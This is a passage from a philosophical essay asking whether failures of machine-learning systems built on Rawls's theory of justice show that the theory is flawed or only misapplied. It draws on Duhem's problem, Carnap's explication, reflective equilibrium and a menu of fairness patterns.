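An unjust country may also still be able to protect liberty. A rich country with working courts can avoid jailing people wrongly even if its police are biased, so the bias doesn't justify letting a bail tool trade liberty for lower costs. The ranking is still useful for guiding reform there, because it puts preventing wrongful imprisonment ahead of correcting unequal loans.

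Fair equality of opportunity is more flexible. Rawls thought the case for it was less compelling under bad conditions, and that a society might have to give up part of it for a time. Suppose a country has long kept one group out of engineering, and a college now reserves a fifth of its places for that group. Two applicants with the same talent and ambition may then have different chances, contrary to the wording of the principle. Yet the reserved places might help create a society in which the principle holds. Rawls gave no formula for such a case, and Michelson says that reinterpreting him for actual use is "nontrivial and under-specified".

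A defender of Rawls could reply that the conditions are part of his theory, so a faithful developer would build them in. This is a fair reading of the book, but it means no fixed constraint can be faithful in every society. Before a developer writes a constraint, somebody has to judge whether the society can secure the liberty and, if it can't, how long the exception should last.

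## Deciding whether the theory or its application failed

When a system based on Rawls's theory treats people badly, the theory may be wrong, the developers may have used it badly, or both. After discussing the auto-complete model and the job site whose tests many blind candidates couldn't read, Lundgard asks which it was. He starts with the developers, who departed from Rawls by skipping the higher-ranked principles and distributing something much narrower than primary goods. He therefore thinks "a truer operationalization could do better".

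Lundgard doubts that a whole theory of justice belongs in a texting app, where Rawls never meant it to apply, so he calls the theory "only misapplied" rather than flawed.

### Whether the diagnosis follows

Rawls's text supports the charge that the developers misapplied the theory. If they did, the failure isn't evidence against the theory, but the theory could still be unsound.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Lundgard seems to find fault with Rawls's theory. He suggests that developers can't operationalize it without also encoding a bias against disabled people, because Sen's criticism of primary goods also applies to machine learning. If Sen is right, developers who implemented the theory in full would build that bias into their system.

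These two positions are compatible, because a more faithful version could do better and still be biased. The argument that Sen's criticism carries over to accuracy works in only one direction. If primary goods are too insensitive to people's differences, then accuracy, which is narrower, is too. But the failure of accuracy is no evidence against primary goods, because the full set could succeed where one narrow measure fails.

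The case against Rawls's measure therefore has to rest on Sen's own argument, which the auto-complete model does not strengthen. It is fair to say that the two cases show only that the developers misapplied the theory. Someone who accepts Sen's argument should conclude that the theory is flawed as well as misapplied.

### Duhem's problem

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, described a similar difficulty in physics. Newton had thought of light as a stream of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Many took this as proof that light doesn't consist of projectiles. Duhem replied that the prediction also relied on assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles, and that the mistake could be there. In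 general:

If H, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are all true, then O will happen. O doesn't happen, so at least one of them is false.

H is the hypothesis the physicist wants to test, the A's are everything else needed for the prediction, and O is the predicted observation. The experiment doesn't show which assumption to give up.

In another of Duhem's examples, an experiment by Otto Wiener seemed to refute a claim about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep the claim if they used a different quantity to measure the light's intensity. A defender of Rawls does something similar when she keeps the difference principle and replaces accuracy with a better measure.

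In ethics, O is a moral judgment, such as the judgment that a system's results are acceptable. Held, in *The Validity of Moral Theories*, argues that we can test moral theories in this way, by moral experience. For the auto-complete model, the assumptions are roughly these:

| Part | What the developers assumed | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Inequalities should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible | The size of the gap, or the total benefit, may matter too |
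| Rule | Minimizing the highest group loss expresses that principle | The principle may not be just without the higher-ranked ones |
| Measure | More accurate predictions are a benefit | Speakers may prefer control over the suggestions |
| Proxy data | Paid typists can stand in for speakers of the dialect | Speakers may react differently |
| Setting | A principle for major institutions suits a phone app | An app may need a different principle |
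| Conditions | Society respects both dialects equally | Past mockery may make imitation insulting |

If speakers find the app insulting and we judge this unjust, at least one of the six assumptions must be false, which leaves 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible combinations of false assumptions. Whether speakers are insulted also has to be checked, and nobody has done so for this model, so Lundgard was diagnosing a failure that might happen.

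Duhem's argument doesn't make every assumption equally suspect, however. For simplicity, suppose that only the principle and the measure are in doubt, that they are independent, and that the app fails if either is wrong. Someone who starts out 90% confident in the principle and 60% confident in the measure should expect the app to succeed 54% of the time. If it fails, she should mostly blame the measure, because the chance that the measure is wrong rises from 40% to 87%, while the chance that the principle is wrong rises from 10% to 22%.

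For someone who starts out only 50% confident in the principle, the same failure should raise the chance that the principle is wrong to 71% and the chance that the measure is wrong to 57%. Both people have reasoned correctly from different starting points, so a follower of Rawls and a critic could go on disagreeing after many failures unless they find a way to examine the principle and the measure separately.

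### Repairing the departure

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart and has to infer the cause from symptoms, rather than to a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel. Developers are somewhere in between, because they can often rebuild a system with one part changed and see whether the failure persists.

Naser's hiring simulation would be easy to repair in this way. It gave priority to men because Naser identified the worst off by the model's accuracy. If Naser kept the difference principle but identified the worst off by their chances of being hired, and the priority for men disappeared, we would know that the use of accuracy had caused it.

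A failure that persists after a fix is harder to interpret. Suppose a job test is incompatible with screen readers and also gives people who use them too little time. The developers make it compatible, but blind candidates still fail because they run out of time. Compatibility still mattered, because either fault alone was enough to exclude them. If the developers fix both faults and the candidates pass, that doesn't prove the principle behind the system is right.

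Of the two departures from Rawls's theory, the choice of measure is more likely to explain any insult the auto-complete model causes. A measure closer to primary goods would be more likely to help, because Rawls's list of them includes the social bases of self-respect. Adding his higher-ranked principles would hardly change a keyboard, so it probably wouldn't remove the insult. A team could test this by letting speakers turn the dialect suggestions on and off.

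Anyone who blames the application is predicting, in effect, that a more faithful version will do better. Astronomers made a similar prediction when Uranus didn't follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts. They kept the theory and guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unknown planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Newton's theory was at fault that time, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

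### Looking for the objection before the algorithm

If philosophers made the same objection to a theory before anyone had put it into an algorithm, the algorithm can't be the only source of the problem. Sen raised the case of disability against Rawls in 1979, and Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Harsanyi's objection applies to a model that lowers the majority's accuracy from 95% to 65% in order to raise the minority's from 60% to 61%, and better data or code wouldn't answer it.

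An objection that predates machine learning can still misapply Rawls's theory. Harsanyi also complained that Rawls would tell poor countries that no amount of economic development could justify any loss of civil liberties. But Rawls ranked liberty first only for societies that can establish the basic liberties effectively, so the objection is at least partly mistaken.

A new objection to an algorithm might also reveal a flaw that was always in the rule it applies. Officials tend to make quiet exceptions when a rule gives a ridiculous result, while a computer makes only the exceptions someone has programmed.

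### Checking what the theory permits

Duhem distinguished experiments that test a theory from experiments that only use one. Someone who wants to light a bulb may measure a battery and rely on electrical theory without meaning to test it. If the bulb stays dark, she checks the wiring first. Hashimoto and colleagues used Rawls in much the same way. They wanted to protect minority users, not to find out whether the difference principle is true.

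It therefore matters whether the theory recommends, forbids or doesn't cover a particular use. Rawls's remarks about small decisions and private associations are a warning and not quite a prohibition. His theory doesn't recommend that a company train its keyboard by maximin, so if doing so produced a bad keyboard, that wouldn't contradict the theory.

In other cases the theory clearly forbids the application. Rawls's theory, for example, forbids a bail tool that jails more innocent people to save money in a country that could afford not to. Anyone who condemns that result agrees with Rawls, so it would be odd to count it against his theory, even if the tool's developers had quoted him.

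This kind of check can show that a theory isn't at fault for a particular result, but it can't show that the theory is right about the cases it does cover.

### Serving young city-dwellers first

Two researchers in language technology put the blame in the opposite place from Lundgard. They say their field has taken its definition of fairness from Rawls, under which a technology is fair if it performs as well as possible for the least advantaged. They think this definition lets developers serve young, urban English speakers first, on the grounds that cheap tests and quick feedback will eventually benefit everyone.

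One of their examples is a Danish speech recognizer that a multinational company trained on the voices of people aged 20 to 30 in Denmark's largest cities. It worked well for that group and terribly for others. The researchers cite anecdotal evidence of error rates up to ten times as high for some people outside a product's target group. They also criticize developers who test a product on a representative sample of its current users, because the people it serves badly may already have stopped using it.

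They would replace Rawls's principle with one from the philosopher Kai Nielsen. Nielsen would first provide for a community's shared needs, for the upkeep of its economy, and for differences in people's needs and preferences. Everyone would then have a right to an equal share of the remaining income and wealth. For speech recognition, the researchers take this to mean roughly equal performance for every group, with allowances for conditions such as dyslexia. They give three reasons why the gap between groups matters more than how well the worst-served group does in absolute terms:

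1. People leave a product that works badly for them, and it then improves even less for their group. A small gap keeps everyone among the users. Systems also improve so fast that any extra performance gained by tolerating a gap may soon be out of date.
2. A large gap is often a sign that the model has learned an unreliable shortcut. For example, young people might use "fast-paced" as praise in film reviews while older people don't. A model that performs equally well for both is more likely to have learned patterns that hold for everyone.
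3. The best-served users set everyone's expectations. The larger the gap, the more disappointed the others will be.

The first reason supports worst-group training about as well as it supports equality, because people in Hashimoto and colleagues' model leave in response to their own group's loss, whatever other groups get. In the second, the gap is a symptom of something else. A developer could close the gap by adding random errors for young users, but the model would still rely on its shortcut. The third is more clearly about the gap itself. But if disappointed people give up a useful product, they are also worse off in absolute terms, which the difference principle can already take into account.

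The larger problem is the charge against Rawls. The researchers say there is little evidence that starting with young city-dwellers helps the people it leaves out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, the only material inequalities the difference principle permits are those that make the least advantaged better off. If the researchers are right about the facts, the principle condemns the practice too. Suppose a company can start with city users or develop its product for both groups at once:

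| Plan | Accuracy for young city users | Accuracy for older rural users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| City first, if the benefits spread | 97% | 85% | 12 points |
| City first, if they don't spread | 97% | 60% | 37 points |
| Both groups from the start | 88% | 80% | 8 points |

If the benefits don't spread, Rawls's rule and a rule that minimizes the gap each favor serving both groups from the start. They differ only if the benefits do spread, because starting with the city then brings rural users to 85% instead of 80%. The researchers seem to think this seldom happens, so most of their evidence counts against developers who use Rawls as an excuse rather than against Rawls.

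The objection that arises when the rules disagree predates the technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that strict egalitarians have struggled to explain why a society shouldn't allow an inequality that benefits its poorest members. Some of Rawls's critics answer that equality expresses solidarity, and others that inequality gives the rich power over the poor. Rawls replied to the worry about power that his first principle protects people's political influence. Neither concern seems very strong for a speech recognizer that works slightly better in Copenhagen, though that might change if people needed one to contact a public office.

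Developers would have even less of an excuse under a stricter reading of Rawls. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to inequalities that are necessary only because talented people hold out for higher pay. Similarly, a company might say that it can't serve rural Danes until it has made enough money from young Americans. If it could afford to serve both now but wants the larger profit, the inequality is necessary only because of the company's own demands.

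The researchers could reply that the principle is too easy to abuse, since anyone can promise that the benefits will arrive later. They point out that many papers promise to extend a method from English to other languages, and that the extension often never comes. The complaint is reasonable, but a company required to provide equal performance could just as easily promise it in ten years. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a principle that requires a particular distribution also has to specify when. Either principle would be harder to abuse if developers published, by a fixed date, results for the people they left out, and included people who have stopped using the product.

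The researchers are more forgiving of their own principle. They consider a translation system that scores equally well for dyslexic and other readers, although dyslexic readers find its output less useful. They blame the scoring method, which ignores readability, and keep the principle of equality. This seems right, but a defender of Rawls can likewise blame the application and keep the principle when developers look for the least advantaged only among their current customers.

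### When "only misapplied" becomes a shield

Evaluators can also be too forgiving of the theory. Every machine-learning system departs from Rawls somewhere, and no existing society fully meets his assumptions. A defender could therefore blame every bad result on misapplication, and nothing would count against the theory.

Harsanyi accused Rawls himself of a similar escape. Suppose that people today have an income of 100 each, and that better technology will give the next generation 150 even if nobody saves. Today's generation is already worse off, and saving 10 each would leave them with 90, so the difference principle forbids them to save anything. Rawls avoided this conclusion by setting the principle aside for savings and assuming that the parties in the original position care about later generations. Harsanyi called this assumption "ad hoc", since the parties are self-interested in every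 other respect.

Utilitarians had the opposite problem. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey had shown that their theory could require people to save more than half of the national income. Harsanyi argued that Ramsey had overestimated how much later generations gain from investment. For example, countries spent fortunes on canals just before railways made them nearly useless. Harsanyi didn't regard this correction as ad hoc, because there are reasons to believe it even for someone who doesn't want to rescue utilitarianism.

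Rawls's defenders can use the same standard. He published the limits on his principles decades before anyone applied them to keyboard software, and his reasons for those limits had nothing to do with software. A defender would have no such reasons for claiming, just after a failed launch, that the theory doesn't cover apps with fewer than a million users.

It also helps to say in advance what would count as a fair test of the theory. If a prosperous society followed all of Rawls's principles to the letter and many disabled people there still couldn't get to work or visit their friends, nobody could blame the application. Sen and Rawls's defenders disagree about whether this could happen, and they can argue about it without any algorithm. Leaving keyboards out of the theory's scope doesn't protect it from this kind of objection.

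Duhem thought scientists should eventually stop defending a failing theory. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's view doesn't imply that people can always save a hypothesis by changing something else. Duhem thought it unreasonable to keep propping up the "worm-eaten columns" of a building that was tottering everywhere. He relied on what he called good sense to judge when to stop, and warned that vanity makes physicists too indulgent towards their own theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether good sense helps much, since keeping Newton's theory and positing an unseen planet led to the discovery of Neptune but failed with Vulcan. Good sense may help even less in ethics, where people also disagree about whether a result is unjust.

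Some philosophers would judge a theory by its usefulness. Lundgard describes the view that a principle nobody can put into practice is not yet a serious candidate for dealing with urgent injustices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the main purpose of theories of justice is to inform decisions about our own societies, and that there will never be a purely Rawlsian society. On this view, a theory that people can only misapply is defective, even if nobody has refuted it.

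A defender could answer that Rawls's theory guides some real decisions, such as how to fund schools or whether a court may trade liberty for savings, and doesn't have to guide all of them. This is a better defense than saying that a theory can describe justice correctly and still be useless, which would give developers no reason to consult it. But the keyboard company still has to choose between a model that is better on average and one that is better for the minority, and if Rawls's principle isn't meant for that choice, the company needs some other reason for making it.

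## Whether faithfulness is the right test of success

Faithfulness to a theory doesn't guarantee a good result. If a theory held that noblemen deserve extra votes, a system would be more unjust the more faithfully it implemented that theory. Rawls's theory is far better, but a developer who turned its ranking of liberty above income into a fixed rule could still let people starve in a very poor country.

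A system can also do good without following any particular philosopher. For example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes an outreach system that helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, distribute rental assistance more effectively. If the system keeps people in their homes, it would be strange to call it a failure just because it doesn't implement fair equality of opportunity.

Faithfulness therefore tells us whether a translation is accurate, and we need some other standard to tell us whether the result is any good.

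### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* uses the word "planet" as an example. Before 2006, astronomers had no binding definition of the word, and they kept finding objects similar to the nine known planets. In 2006 they agreed that a planet must orbit the Sun, be heavy enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighborhood around its orbit. Pluto was the only one of the nine that didn't meet all three conditions.

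Nobody can prove such a definition correct, because the old concept was too vague. Carnap judged a new concept by its exactness, similarity to the old one, fruitfulness and simplicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, all four are matters of degree, and Carnap allowed large departures from ordinary usage. For instance, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful in their research.

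We can judge worst-group loss in the same way, as a replacement for the difference principle.

The formula is very precise once someone has chosen the groups and the loss, but making that choice can be most of the difficulty. Suppose a speech recognizer has an error rate of 10% for younger women, 30% for older women, 20% for younger men and 12% for older men, and the four groups are the same size. If we group users by gender, women are worst off, at 20%. If we group them by age, older people are, at 21%. If we use both, older women are, at 30%. The formula doesn't determine which grouping to use, so some of Rawls's vagueness about the least advantaged remains in the choice of groups.

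Worst-group loss is weakest on similarity. It keeps Rawls's priority for the worst-off group and his willingness to accept inequalities that help that group. But the astronomers' definition kept eight of the nine clearest cases, whereas a speech recognizer's error rate has no bearing on Rawls's clearest cases, such as wages, taxes and schooling. The same formula would be much closer to Rawls if the loss measured how far each social class's prospects fell short of some target, so the poor likeness comes more from the losses developers usually choose than from the formula.

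Carnap called a concept fruitful if it helps people state general laws or prove theorems. Worst-group loss is fruitful in this sense. Hashimoto and colleagues proved how much reweighting is enough to protect a group of a given size, and later researchers built training methods for chatbots on a similar objective. But these results are about models, and people have learned little from them about what a society owes its unskilled laborers.

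Worst-group loss is also very simple, but Carnap ranked simplicity below the other three criteria, so simplicity can't make up for the lack of similarity to the difference principle. Worst-group loss seems to be a good concept for machine learning but a poor replacement for that principle.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication doesn't solve the original problem and only serves "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems are confusions caused by the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when we speak more exactly. This reply doesn't help much here, because whether an entrepreneur's higher pay is fair to laborers is not a confusion about words, and the question remains open after a developer has calculated every error rate.

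A developer can meet Carnap's standard more easily by starting from a different vague concept, such as that of a speech recognizer that treats its users fairly. Worst-group loss is reasonably similar to that concept, and Rawls's theory is then only the source of the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that one concept can have several exact replacements for different purposes, so a developer could use worst-group loss for one product without having to show that equal accuracy is the wrong standard for every other. Someone who cares only about faithfulness doesn't have this flexibility, because they judge success solely by similarity to the theory, while Carnap would give up some similarity for a more useful concept.

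### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Rawls defended his principles by reflective equilibrium rather than expecting readers to accept them on his authority. In this method, people compare principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* repeats an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that shows how applying a principle might lead someone to revise it. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only forty units. Someone who believes in equal shares would give everyone four, and all ten would die. She can hardly accept that, so she changes her principle to saving as many people as possible, which lets eight live. She may then notice that officials could follow the new principle and still pick all eight from one ethnic group, so she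 adds a lottery.

By this standard, a developer should follow Rawls as long as his principles fit her considered judgments, and may depart from the text when they don't. This is consistent with Rawls's own practice, since he used the method himself and kept revising his theory. Even a perfectly faithful system would fail if people couldn't accept its results after careful thought.

However, the method needs some judgments that people are sure of. Rawls could start from the judgments that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and expect any theory to fit them. Settled judgments about algorithms are much scarcer. People still disagree about which side was right in the COMPAS dispute. With so few settled judgments, a developer could easily adjust her own until they fit the objective she had already built.

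She can reduce this risk by using judgments from outside machine learning. We are quite sure that it is wrong to jail an innocent person, whatever we think about false positive rates. The designer of a bail tool can start from that judgment, though it doesn't help the designer of a keyboard.

It would also help to write the judgments down before testing the system. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun observe that descriptions of the method have been fairly vague. They offer a formal model containing a person's commitments and a theory meant to systematize them. A developer probably doesn't need a formal model, but she could keep a dated list of her commitments so that others can see which ones she dropped and when.

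A developer who ends up far from Rawls's theory may still be talking about justice. Rawls distinguished the concept of justice from particular conceptions of it. He thought people with rival theories agree that institutions should make no arbitrary distinctions between people and properly balance their competing claims. They disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

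Brun (2022), in *Re-engineering contested concepts*, doubts that rival theorists always share such a core, and notes that some critics rejected even Rawls's general definition. Brun thinks rivals can have a real disagreement if they share a starting point in ordinary language and in some of their judgments. For example, two developers might both start from the judgment that a speech recognizer shouldn't fail everyone with a particular accent, but one might then want equal accuracy and the other the highest possible minimum accuracy. They have a real disagreement about fairness, even if neither follows Rawls.

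### Coming close to justice

No real system gives everybody exactly what a theory of justice requires. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* therefore treats such a theory as an ideal that systems only approximate. We should ask how far a system is from the ideal and whether its mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others. On this view, fairness metrics address only the second question.

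Suppose twenty students all deserve a B. Eighteen belong to group 1 and two to group 2. One teacher gives a B to everyone in group 1 and a C to both students in group 2. Another teacher gives a C to two students picked at random and a B to the rest. Both teachers have made two mistakes, so they are equally close to the ideal, but only the first is biased against group 2. A bank clerk who tosses a coin for each loan will get many decisions wrong, but an applicant's group won't affect the chance of getting a loan. A metric that compares the groups would detect the first teacher's bias but not the clerk's errors.

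The paper also applies this idea to maximin. Two companies each employ six people, who fall into two groups by the first letter of their names. The groups are equally talented and motivated, and group B is marginalized:

| Hourly wage | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | Anna | Berta |
| €20 | Berta | Basti |
| €30 | Anton | Barbara |
| €40 | Basti | Anna |
| €50 | Adriana | Anton |
| €60 | Barbara | Adriana |

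Both companies pay the same six wages, so maximin and leximin rank them equally. But the three lowest-paid people at company 2 are all in group B, which is a reason to prefer company 1. An objective that raises the lowest group average would also rank company 1 higher, since that average is €30 at company 1 and €20 at company 2.

Group averages can obscure who needs help most. Suppose 95 people in one group have a benefit of 100 and the other five have 10, while everyone in a second group has 60. The averages are 95.5 and 60, so a worst-group objective would favor the second group, even though the five people who are worst off are in the first. This is a serious fault in a translation of a theory about individuals, but less serious in a translation of Rawls, who compared social classes, as the paper acknowledges.

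Faithfulness still matters when a system can only approximate an ideal, because nobody can measure the distance from an ideal without first saying what the ideal is. Approximation also raises the question of who should bear the system's mistakes. The preprint of *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* suggests that most theories don't answer this question because they treat operationalization as a technical matter rather than a moral one.

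A system closer to the ideal isn't always better. In the earlier example, equal lending looked closer to a just society than unequal lending did, but it lowered the minority's credit scores.

It is also hard to measure how far a model falls short of the difference principle, because that depends on what other models the developer could have built. A developer who never looked for a better model could easily believe she had reached the ideal.

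### A menu of patterns

In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) give designers a wider choice. Designers decide how to measure benefit, which groups to compare, which people have equal claims, and what pattern the benefits should follow. The usual fairness metrics are particular combinations of these choices. For example, a bank might be required to approve the same share of men and women among applicants who would repay. That requirement assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone, that only people who would repay have a claim, and that equality is the right pattern.

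U₀ and U₁ are the expected benefits to two groups when we compare only people with equal claims. Suppose a designer can choose among three systems, P, Q and R. P gives each group 50, Q gives them 60 and 70, and R gives them 55 and 100.

| Pattern | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | U₀ = U₁ | P |
| Maximin | Maximize min(U₀, U₁) | Q |
| Prioritarian | Maximize k × U(worse-off group) + U(better-off group), with k > 1 | R, if k = 2 |
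| Sufficientarian | U₀ ≥ t and U₁ ≥ t | Q or R, if t = 55 |

A prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse-off group but still counts gains to the other. In this example she would switch from R to Q if k were greater than 6. A sufficientarian wants everyone to have enough and doesn't object to inequalities above that level.

The measure matters as much as the pattern. Baumann and colleagues imagine a drug that cures cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. Over the next year, a patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life without the drug, 0.8 years if they take it and have side effects, and nothing if they take it and have none. The drug is therefore worth taking only for someone with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Minority patients are more likely to have them because researchers tested the drug in clinical trials with an unrepresentative sample.

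Suppose that 80% of majority patients and 40% of minority patients have a 90% chance of avoiding side effects, and that everyone else has a 30% chance. If the hospital treats only the patients who can expect to benefit, the average loss is 0.144 years for the majority and 0.272 for the minority. If it treats 60% of each group instead, starting with the patients most likely to benefit, the losses rise to 0.208 and 0.304. Equal treatment rates make both groups worse off, so maximin would rule them out if it were applied to health rather than to treatment.

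A designer who picks maximin from this menu has chosen a pattern rather than implemented Rawls's theory, and she has to explain why that pattern suits cancer treatment. This seems more honest than citing Rawls, but she won't find the explanation in the menu. A company could test its product first and then pick whichever pattern the product already satisfies. If it set t at 50, for instance, all three systems in the table would count as sufficient.

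The formulas also compare group averages, which can defeat the purpose of a pattern. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, by three of the four researchers behind the menu, makes this criticism. Suppose people need 10 units of food to survive, and in a group of 100, 95 have 9 units and five have 40. The average is 10.55, so the group passes the sufficientarian test even though 95% of its members starve. The later paper would instead compare the share of people in each group who have enough.

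### Acceptance by the people affected

Perhaps a system succeeds if the people it affects accept it. They would help design it and could contest its decisions, and nobody would need to agree on a theory of justice.

People can contest some decisions without a theory of justice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* recounts how Australia's "robodebt" system miscalculated social security overpayments and pursued vulnerable people for the money. To object, a claimant only had to show that the amount was wrong. But if the amount was right and the claimant couldn't afford to repay it, the objection would depend on some view of what a government may fairly demand.

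Designing a system together also requires a view about fairness. Suppose 900 majority users and 100 minority users vote on the two models from the earlier example, and everyone votes for the model that serves them better. Model A wins by 900 to 100. The company could instead give each group a veto, or ask people to vote as if they didn't know their group, but choosing any of these procedures means deciding how much the minority's interests should count.

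Somebody also has to decide which objections deserve an answer. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* recommends that people who care about social acceptability follow the views of those affected, but only as far as these views seem reasonable. The condition is sensible, since an employer shouldn't abandon a fair hiring tool because some employees are racist. But the employer then needs some idea of fairness to recognize the unreasonable views, so acceptance is no longer the only test of success.

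This idea can be much less detailed than Rawls's theory. People who disagree about the difference principle might still agree that everyone deserves to be heard and given a reason. Consultation, as in Lundgard's five-step process, can then supply details that no theory contains, such as that many speakers want a way to switch between dialects.

Acceptance also matters in Rawls's theory, which is why an AI can't write a society's contract for it. But Rawls asked what free and equal citizens could accept, not what people put up with. A family may accept an unfair benefits system because it needs the money and has nowhere else to go, and people may reject a fair system because it takes away a privilege. Acceptance is therefore better evidence about a keyboard, which people understand and can replace, than about a bail tool, which defendants can't escape.

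### Taking inspiration from Rawls or applying the theory

Researchers can take an idea such as the veil of ignorance from Rawls's theory and build something new with it, or they can apply the whole theory, with all its principles and conditions. Both are legitimate, but researchers who have only borrowed an idea shouldn't claim to have applied the whole theory.

A developer who only takes inspiration from Rawls doesn't have to be faithful to his theory. A keyboard company could honestly write, "We trained this model to reduce errors for the group it serves worst, an idea we took from John Rawls." It should also report which groups it compared, how much accuracy the other groups lost, and whether the people it meant to help like the result. But it can't claim that following Rawls makes the keyboard just, or use his argument for the difference principle without the conditions it depends on.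 The company has to defend its objective on other grounds, such as how well it works and whether users accept it.

Faithfulness is the right test for a developer who claims to apply the whole theory, and it is a very demanding one. She would have to show that her system belongs to the basic structure, gives priority to liberty and fair opportunity, and is concerned with people's shares of primary goods. She would also have to explain how far her society meets Rawls's conditions. Even then, because the difference principle applies to institutions taken together, she could claim only that her system contributes to an arrangement that seems to benefit the worst off. And unless Rawls was right, this would not show that the system is just.

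If legislators apply Rawls through the rules that lenders must follow, a lender can claim to obey the law, but the legislators deserve the credit for applying Rawls. A company that voluntarily builds the difference principle into its model can claim that credit itself. But it can also remove the principle in the next update, so it should say which version its claim covers.
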